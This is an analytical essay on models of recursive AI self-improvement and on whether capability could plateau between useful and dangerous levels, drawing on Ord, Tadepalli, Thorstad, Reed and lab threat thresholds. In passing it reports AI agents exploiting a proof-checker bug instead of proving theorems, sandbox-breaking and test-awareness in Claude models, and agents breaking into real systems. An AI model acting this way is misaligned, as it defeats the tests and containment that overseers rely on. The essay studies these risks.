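In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly, to cover everything from people doing almost all of the research with some help from AI to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon run out.

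When people do the research, AI progress might level off only because each advance takes more effort than they can supply. AI systems that do research could then supply that effort and raise capability further. They would help much less if progress had stopped at a physical limit, or because nobody had collected the data that a skill requires.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

Economists often describe research with this equation:

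dA/dt = c × L^m × A^(1−b)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent m is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if m is 1, but raises it by only 52% if m is 0.6. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is above zero, a team of fixed size achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year as A rises.

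In recent work on AI, A usually stands for efficiency, meaning how much research an AI system does with a unit of compute. If AI does all the research, then L = C × A, where C is the amount of compute. Doubling A doubles the AI workforce on the same chips. With C fixed, the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + m − b

and k is another constant. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because the systems become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making the systems more intelligent.

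Growth speeds up if m is greater than b and slows down if m is smaller. If m = 0.6, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 when A doubles. If b = 0.4, harder ideas multiply it by 0.76, so A grows about 15% faster, and r is 1.2. If b = 0.8, harder ideas multiply it by 0.57, so A grows about 13% more slowly, and r is 0.8.

The table shows how A develops if it starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

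| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r = 0.8, relative growth falls from 100% a year initially to 50% in year 5 and 20% in year 20. But A has no ceiling, and in year 20 it reaches 3,125, which the accelerating case reaches in year 4. A human workforce of fixed size, with the same b of 0.8 and the same initial growth, would raise A only about 35-fold in those twenty years, so the feedback can make an enormous difference even when it is too weak to cause an explosion.

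### Acceleration without infinity

Ord takes the infinity in year 5 as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality before then. He also shows that the infinity depends on the equation's form. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log A, for example, the growth rate rises forever, but A is finite at every date. A would also stay finite if it grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after and so on, though it would rise about 310-fold in the first year.

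Ord also adds a generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. Progress is continuous in the equation, but an AI system has to exist before it can help build its successor. If every round takes at least three months, there can be no more than four rounds in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so A can't become infinite in a finite time.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI systems running on them take over the research. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but after that computers double in speed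 every three months. They become sixteen times faster each year, which is extremely fast but is ordinary exponential growth.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades, and designing a better pretraining process takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, within seconds. But improvements to the scaffold would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same.

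He therefore sketches an explosion in several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate of human researchers and accelerates as AI shortens each round of research. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, it settles at a faster exponential rate, and finally it slows towards a plateau. He thinks even a simple speed-up could be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

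### Where the ascent could end

The limits that Ord lists, from those of perfect reasoning down to flaws in the first self-improving systems, could be at very different levels of capability. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, but silicon chips or neural networks might reach their limits long before AI could use all of the Sun's energy. A system could also become so large or complex that further improvements got harder to make, which would stop its progress before it was close to any optimum.

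The plateau could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point, but an explosion could also stall at a modest level. Ord criticises people who assume that it would produce a perfect reasoner. He analyses what kinds of growth are possible and does not estimate how high the plateau would be.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives some reasons to expect a high limit. The first AI systems able to do all AI research would be roughly as capable as human researchers, and there is no particular reason for the limit to be just above that level. Developers will also probably train these systems with far more computation than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. If people can learn to do research with so much less, the algorithms should have plenty of room to improve.

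### More workers and better workers

The equation with a single A treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is implausible. A group of first-year computer science students, however large, would not necessarily do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

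Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of which are needed, and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. In his model, progress accelerates without more compute or more human researchers only if both improve fast enough.

Suppose efficiency rises without limit but AI can do only 90% of research tasks. A laboratory can then move all its human researchers to the remaining 10%, putting ten times as many people on each of those tasks as before. If extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another, these human tasks limit the laboratory to ten times as much research as it did without AI. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far tasks can replace each other, the limit is about 370 times as much.

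Now suppose AI learns to do every task but efficiency stays the same. If the laboratory's chips can do the work of 200 researchers, then the chips and the 100 human researchers together can never do more than the work of 300 people. Automating more tasks only divides the same computing capacity among more tasks.

Tadepalli tests whether both conditions hold by comparing each kind of progress with the growth of research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies. Staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold. Each doubling of research effort has therefore brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), barely above the 1 needed for the process to sustain itself.

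He estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. He counts only the 46% of time-horizon growth that an earlier study attributed to better algorithms rather than more compute. The resulting figure is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, where 1 is again the threshold.

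Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Capability improved fast enough in 85% of them and efficiency in 56%, but both did so in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and the data are poor. His more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. Measuring efficiency better would by itself remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

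In the other 51% of combinations, relative growth eventually slows or stays constant, but the model still has no ceiling. The calculation leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to investigate, which could make an explosion more likely.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

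Forethought uses a similar measure, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the equation with m and b, this returns ratio is m/b, which is 1.5 in the worked case with b = 0.4 and 0.75 in the case with b = 0.8. An explosion again requires a ratio above 1.

A toy example from Forethought shows why 1 is the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting faster. In that case, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

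Researchers have estimated the ratio for several kinds of software. The figures for language models come from Tadepalli's review of published estimates, and the rest come from Forethought.

| Kind of software | Returns ratio |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.2) |
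| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these are above 1, but they measure only efficiency. Eth and Davidson add an allowance for new capabilities and for improvements made after training, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower this to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers' computing power grew each year while the past gains were made. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range allows for either an explosion or a slowdown.

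Progress could be rapid at first even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 32-fold in ten months, and the following two doublings would take roughly as long as the first five together. By then, AI could be far past a plateau that human researchers had reached.

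### Compute for experiments

The reduction for fixed hardware may be too small. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that breaks down a 6,930-fold gain in language-model training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with compute contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might have to rely much more on these other improvements, which raised efficiency by about 9% a year.

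Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a million AI researchers shared the chips of a thousand, each could run only a thousandth as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the kind of formula that Kording and Marinescu apply to the whole economy. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from no replacement to fairly easy replacement. The range may be this wide because the data cover only four companies over eleven years.

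Forethought suggests several ways around a shortage of compute. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can test an idea on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also find mistakes in an experiment before running it, or stop it as soon as the result was clear. But some methods work only at large scale, and small experiments would miss them.

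Training time is another obstacle, because the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a developer could train a system in a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute for it. They think training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. On Ord's analysis, shortening training could sustain the acceleration only until training reached some minimum time. Progress might then continue exponentially but could not keep accelerating in the same way.

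### What the laboratories report

AI companies have some of the missing numbers but publish only part of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported a broader measure, for which it sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they took, and rated how far AI had taken over each one. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and as Tadepalli notes, the company published only the totals.

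OpenAI has published a chart of what its researchers spend on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI on his blog, reads the chart as showing that daily spending per researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

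These self-reported figures show that the companies rely on AI much more than they did a year ago, but not how much faster their research has become. A researcher who spends four times as much does not necessarily discover four times as much. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to the share of research it does. If writing code took up 40% of a project and AI reduced that time to nothing, the project would be finished only 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI had completely taken over the work that filled 26% of staff time, and the staff had moved to the remaining work, research would be about 35% faster.

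The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than either number alone. If it continued, most of the work could be automated fairly soon, although the remaining tasks may be the hardest. The recent acceleration in AI capabilities could be an early effect of the feedback, but it could also come from reinforcement learning, more compute or larger staffs, and the published figures don't separate these causes. Anthropic says that AI can't yet design and develop its successor on its own, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

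*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, aims in part to improve measurement. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill say they want to know whether AI's help with research will make capabilities grow faster than they already do. Tadepalli notes that the paper also separates efficiency from capability. It focuses on measuring how strongly research responds to each, whereas he calculates the responses from a model of tasks. His approach requires more assumptions but makes better use of past data.

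### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has justified the growth rates needed for an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving systems quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim of such rapid growth starts out very implausible and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

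He also warns against assuming that accelerating growth will continue. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity in 2026. Population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s, they got fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. *Summary*, a forum post that condenses his paper, adds that even a small decline matters if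 it compounds. If each round of research is 10% less productive than the one before, productivity falls by 88% after twenty rounds.

However, the exponent b in the research equation already represents this decline. The outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it. If each round of AI research doubled the number of AI researchers, they would still make 80% more progress than in the previous round even if each were 10% less productive.

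Thorstad's example from computing illustrates the difference. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. To keep the pace constant, research effort must therefore have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Forethought reports similar estimates for computer hardware, of 5 to 7 doublings per doubling of effort, though it thinks they may be somewhat too high. Ideas got much harder to find, but a research workforce that had grown in proportion to chip capacity would have far outpaced the decline in productivity.

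Drug research shows that not every field is like this, and AI software could turn out to be more like drugs than chips. Thorstad is right that a few favourable estimates can't support a forecast of growth over many orders of magnitude. But the claim that AI researchers would get past a plateau reached by people needs much less evidence, because getting past it might take only modest extra progress. His examples also show research slowing down rather than stopping.

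### Improving what can be measured

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly make AI superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks that automated researchers confined to a data centre would improve whatever their tests measured, and that the scores would increasingly overstate what the systems could do outside. He admits that some of his claims are bombastic.

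Reed observes that current systems become good at what they can practise. Programmers have left an enormous record of their actual work, because code is text. For most other jobs, the record consists of descriptions and advice. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion, but he finds that it doesn't play very well. Similarly, training on descriptions of a business negotiation is a poor substitute for negotiating. Learning more from each example would not solve the problem, because many tasks have no examples to learn from.

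AI researchers could create simulations to practise in, but they would have to know whether the simulations were realistic, which is hard even in programming. Reed cites evidence that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. Similarly, in an experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents exploited a bug in a proof checker instead of proving theorems. Simulations also can't provide information that doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company can't use one to find out what customers will pay for a new product if the customers don't yet know themselves.

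A better learning algorithm might overcome this. AI systems could start each job with little practical knowledge and learn it within days, as able people sometimes do. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop such an algorithm, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test it on. That seems too pessimistic. Researchers already have many varied tasks in mathematics, programming and games, and they could hide some kinds of task from a system, then measure how quickly it learned them. It is uncertain how well fast learning on such tasks would carry over to work with people.

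Ord reaches a related conclusion from the mathematics. A measure such as efficiency could rise without limit while a broader measure of intelligence levelled off, if extra efficiency didn't help with some kinds of task. Even an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would mean only that a system could do tasks of that kind with perfect reliability. The system might still be bad at learning new things or coming up with original ideas.

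Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he doesn't expect the world to look normal in fifty years. He expects AI companies to get the missing information by deploying their systems throughout the economy, one industry at a time. In Ord's terms, each round of improvement would include a period of real use that might last months or years. But AI companies are not isolated in the way Reed imagines, because millions of people already use their systems. Every new use that pays for itself can also provide data for the next system.

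## Whether a plateau could fall between useful and dangerous levels

Even if AI capability levels off despite AI systems doing much of the research, the window argument works only if AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous.

*Bounded AI might be viable* calls a field "high-risk" if the abilities that would do great good in it are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. It says such fields are common and include medical research, psychotherapy and self-driving cars. AI companies now test their models against thresholds for dangerous abilities, which provides some evidence of how much the useful and dangerous abilities overlap.

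### Finding flaws in software

People who defend or attack computer systems look for flaws that nobody else has noticed. Defenders then write a fix, while attackers write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders often write exploits too, to check that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that models are improving in ways that help both sides.

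OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
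- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra 20 serious, recently published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and Astra also found and used two flaws that were not yet public. In another test, it built a chain of exploits that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a certain file.

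Defenders value the same skill. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it roughly doubled the previous version's results when searching for new flaws. A model too weak to find these flaws would have been less dangerous, but also much less useful to Mozilla.

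If the Critical threshold marks the dangerous level, AI has already passed it in cybersecurity, and no later plateau can fall below it. But the threshold is one company's judgement about where it needs stronger precautions, not a measure of the point at which catastrophe becomes possible. OpenAI concluded that safeguards made Astra safe enough to release. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, so the danger does not come only from malicious users.

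### Medicines and weapons

Biology seems to leave more room for a plateau between useful and dangerous levels. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this conclusion much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

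Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which people used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report in these exercises has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overestimate the novelty of ideas that differed only slightly from existing work.

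These results give the window argument some support. A system that saves a research team three weeks is useful, and if CB-2 marks the dangerous level, a plateau at the level of Mythos 5.2 would fall below it. But a plateau below CB-2 would probably also rule out much of what people hope for in medicine. A system able to replace a leading expert in designing a new biological weapon could probably replace one in designing a new treatment, because both jobs involve predicting how molecules and organisms behave in the body. And if help with known weapons counts as catastrophic, AI has passed the dangerous level in biology as well.

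It is also hard to tell how close a model is to CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what results would have changed its decision. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, points out that the evidence depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The definition of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could be above the threshold under one wording and below it under the other.

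The difficulty of filtering requests is further evidence that useful and dangerous capabilities overlap. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable and Mythos "are the same underlying model", but Fable has stricter safeguards. Fable is available to the public and refuses most biology research, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *Access versus catastrophe*, reports that Anthropic made an earlier version of Fable refuse about 85% fewer biology requests because it was turning away too many harmless ones. That version still blocked virology and toxicology, although vaccine research needs virology and every new drug needs toxicology tests.

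A user's profession isn't enough to show whether their use of AI is dangerous either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have helped develop biological weapons.

Developers can partly separate useful abilities from dangerous ones by choosing what to train. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes a model that matches Anthropic's strongest systems on many practical tasks but is weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. This is good evidence that useful work in offices and software companies doesn't require the highest level of every dangerous ability. But the separation was incomplete, since Anthropic still treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1.

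The skill of planning research is harder to separate by subject. Whether researchers are developing a vaccine or a weapon, they need to identify an open question, take account of earlier findings and put the experiments in a sensible order. A developer can leave virology papers out of the training data, but a system without general planning skill would be a poor research assistant. Aguirre (2025) also warns in *Keep the Future Human* that it may be hard to build a very capable general system without making it easy for someone to turn it into an autonomous one.

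An AI that can plan research can also speed up AI development. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 remains below its threshold for accelerating the company's own research. Mowshowitz disputes this because METR had just estimated a large acceleration in that research. A system useful enough to plan scientific projects might therefore help end the plateau that was supposed to keep its capabilities at a safe level.

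### Why harm might reach its limit first

Noise, slow experiments and missing data limit harmful projects as well as beneficial ones, so a plateau caused by any of them would reduce both benefit and harm. Anyone who argues that AI could level off between useful and dangerous levels still has to explain why harm would stop increasing first.

Slow experiments may limit AI's benefits more than its dangers. Suppose a new medicine takes two years to design and eight to test, while a weapon takes two years to design and one to test, because its makers don't have to show that it is safe. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the medicine takes 8.2 years instead of 10 (18% less), and the weapon takes 1.2 years instead of 3 (60% less). These durations are invented, but beneficial products generally have to work reliably for many people, while a weapon may need to work only once.

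People making a weapon, however, have to work in secret, so they can't recruit openly, buy whatever equipment they like or ask outside experts to check their work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. Many harmful projects may therefore be limited by a lack of practical knowledge. CB-1 and CB-2 are meant to identify models that could supply that knowledge.

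Some people expect harm to be limited first because defenders have more resources than attackers. Software companies and governments can run more copies of a system than a criminal group can, and developers can give them access to stronger models. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws and defenders repair 99% of them, leaving ten. An attacker with a 5% chance of finding each one has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If defenders repair 99.9%, only one flaw remains and the chance falls to 5%.

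Greater resources can therefore make a large difference, but the defender has to find nearly all the flaws, while the attacker needs only one. Some attackers are also governments with large resources. Repairs protect only the people who install them, and many hospitals and factories run old equipment that nobody updates. Defence in biology is slower still, because a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to millions of people.

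Harmful projects also meet resistance, because people who discover an attack try to stop it, whereas few people try to stop a cure. Luuk's simulations offer some theoretical support for the idea that outside obstacles reduce the advantage of greater capability. In the digital version, a researcher who picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time finishes 8.6 times as fast as one who does so 10% of the time. When some steps require slow authorisation, the advantage falls to 2.8 times. The more capable researcher wastes little time on bad hypotheses, so waiting for permission takes up a larger share of their total time.

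Authorisation also delays beneficial work. Drug developers wait for regulators and hospitals have to approve new equipment, but criminals will avoid an approval process if they can. Luuk therefore wants controls that are hard to avoid, such as hardware that won't act without permission. Such controls could limit harm at a given capability, but somebody has to build them, and they don't make capability itself level off.

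Narrow tools could also provide many of AI's benefits. AlphaFold can predict protein structures but can't run a company or break into a computer. According to Aguirre, it used only about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He thinks giving the world's existing scientists tools like this could bring people almost everything they want from AI. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought the language models of GPT-4's time could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody trained larger ones.

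If Webb is right, the useful level may be quite low, so the dangerous level is more likely to be above it. But narrow tools can be dangerous too. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it had no other abilities and never acted on its own. The success of narrow tools is some reason to choose to build them, but no reason to expect general systems to stop improving.

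Luuk gives a reason why harm might keep growing after intelligence levels off. He treats an agent's effect on the world as depending on its intelligence, its knowledge and its control, meaning the actions it can take. An agent with a tested procedure and the necessary access can do great damage without discovering anything. A ceiling on intelligence would not remove procedures that people had already worked out.

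### A ceiling in the right place

A technical ceiling depends on things like chips, data and algorithms. The dangerous level depends on how well people protect their computers and how quickly they can respond to an epidemic. Nothing obvious connects the two, so a plateau that fell between useful and dangerous would be something of a coincidence.

Suppose the ceiling is equally likely to fall in any of the ten orders of magnitude between today's effective compute and ten billion times as much. Suppose also that the dangerous level takes ten times as much effective compute as the useful level. The chance that the ceiling falls between the two levels would then be one in ten.

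If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, AI would cross this window in a year. The longest tasks it can complete would become about four times as long in that time, according to Ho and colleagues' figures.

The result depends on the assumptions. A window three orders of magnitude wide would raise the chance to 30%. If the useful and dangerous levels were the same, the chance would be zero. If the useful level were three orders above today's, only seven orders would remain once AI reached it, and the chance of stopping in a window one order wide would then be one in seven, or 14%.

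A safe plateau is less likely when there are several dangerous abilities, because each one has to level off below its dangerous level. Suppose cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action each have a 10% chance of levelling off between useful and dangerous. The chance that all three do is 10% if they share a single ceiling, but 0.1% if their ceilings are independent. The ceilings are probably connected to some degree, since the abilities depend on the same chips and training methods. But AI may already have passed the dangerous level in cybersecurity, which alone would rule out a safe plateau.

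Defenders of the window argument can reply that the ceiling is not random, because language models learn mostly from human work. That work contains little that people could not do, so the models' abilities might level off near those of the best people. Society already manages to live with very intelligent people. Aguirre accepts that there is a case that even autonomous AI at the level of human experts could be manageable, but he expects competition and self-improvement to push it past that level.

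This reply makes the coincidence much less surprising, but only if the window lies near the human level. Suppose there is a 50% chance that human training data keep the ceiling within a particular range of two orders of magnitude, with every point in that range equally likely. Otherwise, the ceiling could be anywhere in the original ten orders of magnitude.

| Position of a window one order wide | Chance that the ceiling falls in it |
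|---|---|
| Inside the two orders near human level | 30% |
| Outside them | 5% |

Human-level systems could already be dangerous, since a developer could run many fast copies of a system with the skills of a good hacker. If they are, the argument from human data makes a safe plateau less likely.

Systems that learn by trial can also get past the limits of human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. It is easy to check whether an exploit breaks into a test machine, so a system can practise writing exploits millions of times, far faster than it could practise curing patients. A ceiling caused by human data would therefore probably hold back medicine for longer than cyberattacks, whereas the window argument requires the opposite. Biological weapons fit the argument better, because testing them is also slow and difficult.

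Aguirre points out that people are used to technology being limited by how hard it is to develop. He thinks AI has turned out easier than researchers anticipated, and that "we cannot count on Nature saving us from ourselves" in this case. The 10% example is less pessimistic because it allows a real chance of a plateau in the window, but that chance is too small to rely on when being wrong could be catastrophic.

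### Whether the window would stay open

Even a plateau between useful and dangerous levels might not stay safe, because more people can use a fixed capability as its cost falls. Suppose a system's capability stays the same, and each organisation with access to it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. With five organisations, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 0.5%. With 100 it is 9.5%, and with 1,000 it is 63%.

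Dangerous abilities have already reached cheaper models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model, would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. A few months later, it treated the model's successor, Sonnet 5.5, as having reached CB-1. This may reflect caution as well as greater ability, but it meant Anthropic applied the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as it had used for Opus 5.

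Developers can copy the abilities of another company's model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has taken measures against this. Aguirre expects any capability that developers create to spread eventually, because it is useful software. Once a model's parameters are public, users can usually remove its safeguards.

Better tools can raise the danger too. *Bounded AI might be viable* distinguishes a model's abilities from those of the system that contains it. A model that can only write text can do much more once someone connects it to a web browser, a bank account or a laboratory robot. In Luuk's terms, this increases its control but not its intelligence. A plateau in models would not stop companies from adding these connections, and they would have good commercial reasons to do so.

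New methods could end the plateau. Alexander's argument about ending trends also applies here, since we could estimate only roughly from a plateau's age how long it was likely to last. Thousands of researchers would have a strong incentive to find a way past it, with help from AI systems already useful for research.

A long plateau would, however, give defenders time to catch up. According to the Mozilla engineer, each generation of Claude has left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox. Mythos 5.2 still found many because it was better than its predecessor. If models stopped improving, defenders would gradually find and fix the flaws those models could detect, leaving fewer for attackers with the same models. Governments could also use the time to improve vaccine factories and disease monitoring. So the danger from a fixed level of capability could fall as well as rise. It would probably fall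 fastest in large, well-maintained software projects and slowest in biology and neglected equipment.

### Stopping on purpose

People could also try to stop AI development between the useful and dangerous levels, instead of hoping it levels off there. This would answer the objection that a plateau in that range would be a coincidence, because people would choose where to stop. It would also require conditions that a natural plateau would provide automatically.

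*Bounded AI might be viable* describes a space with a dimension for every ability. Some combinations of abilities are strong enough to deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence, and some could cause a catastrophe that nobody can interrupt. The "Goldilocks Zone" contains the combinations that are in the first group but not the second. A laboratory assistant in this zone could read the scientific literature, search for possible drugs and design tests on cells. It would not be good at modelling human psychology or at the computer engineering that might let it copy itself elsewhere. An independent person or program would check each experiment before it began.

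Bounded AI would require developers to know which abilities to exclude, remove them without ruining the useful ones, and verify the result, whereas a natural plateau would hold even if nobody could measure it. Developers would also need to understand the field well enough to predict what could go wrong, which is why the proposal excludes full automation of AI safety research. If they were unsure about a system's abilities, they would need to be able to interrupt it in time.

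Testing is becoming harder in at least one way. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suggested more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The laboratory assistant example also shows that Bounded AI addresses harm that systems cause on their own better than it addresses misuse. Excluding certain abilities would mainly prevent the system from escaping or manipulating people. A malicious user might still ask a system that is good at designing drugs to design a poison. The proposal explicitly leaves open whether the zone exists, how large it is and whether a system inside it would stay there.

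Aguirre distinguishes useful systems from dangerous ones by how they combine three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks systems with one or two of these can be useful tools, but that people should not build systems with very high levels of all three until they can guarantee control. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that answers questions on every subject can be general and intelligent without acting by itself. Under his proposal, developers who combined all three would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been negligent, while developers of safer designs could qualify for ordinary liability.

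His limits on computation would start at 10^27 operations in total for any model's output and 10^20 operations a second while the model runs. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them, so governments could enforce the limits through the supply chain. Chips could report their location, connect only to approved chips or stop working when a licence expired.

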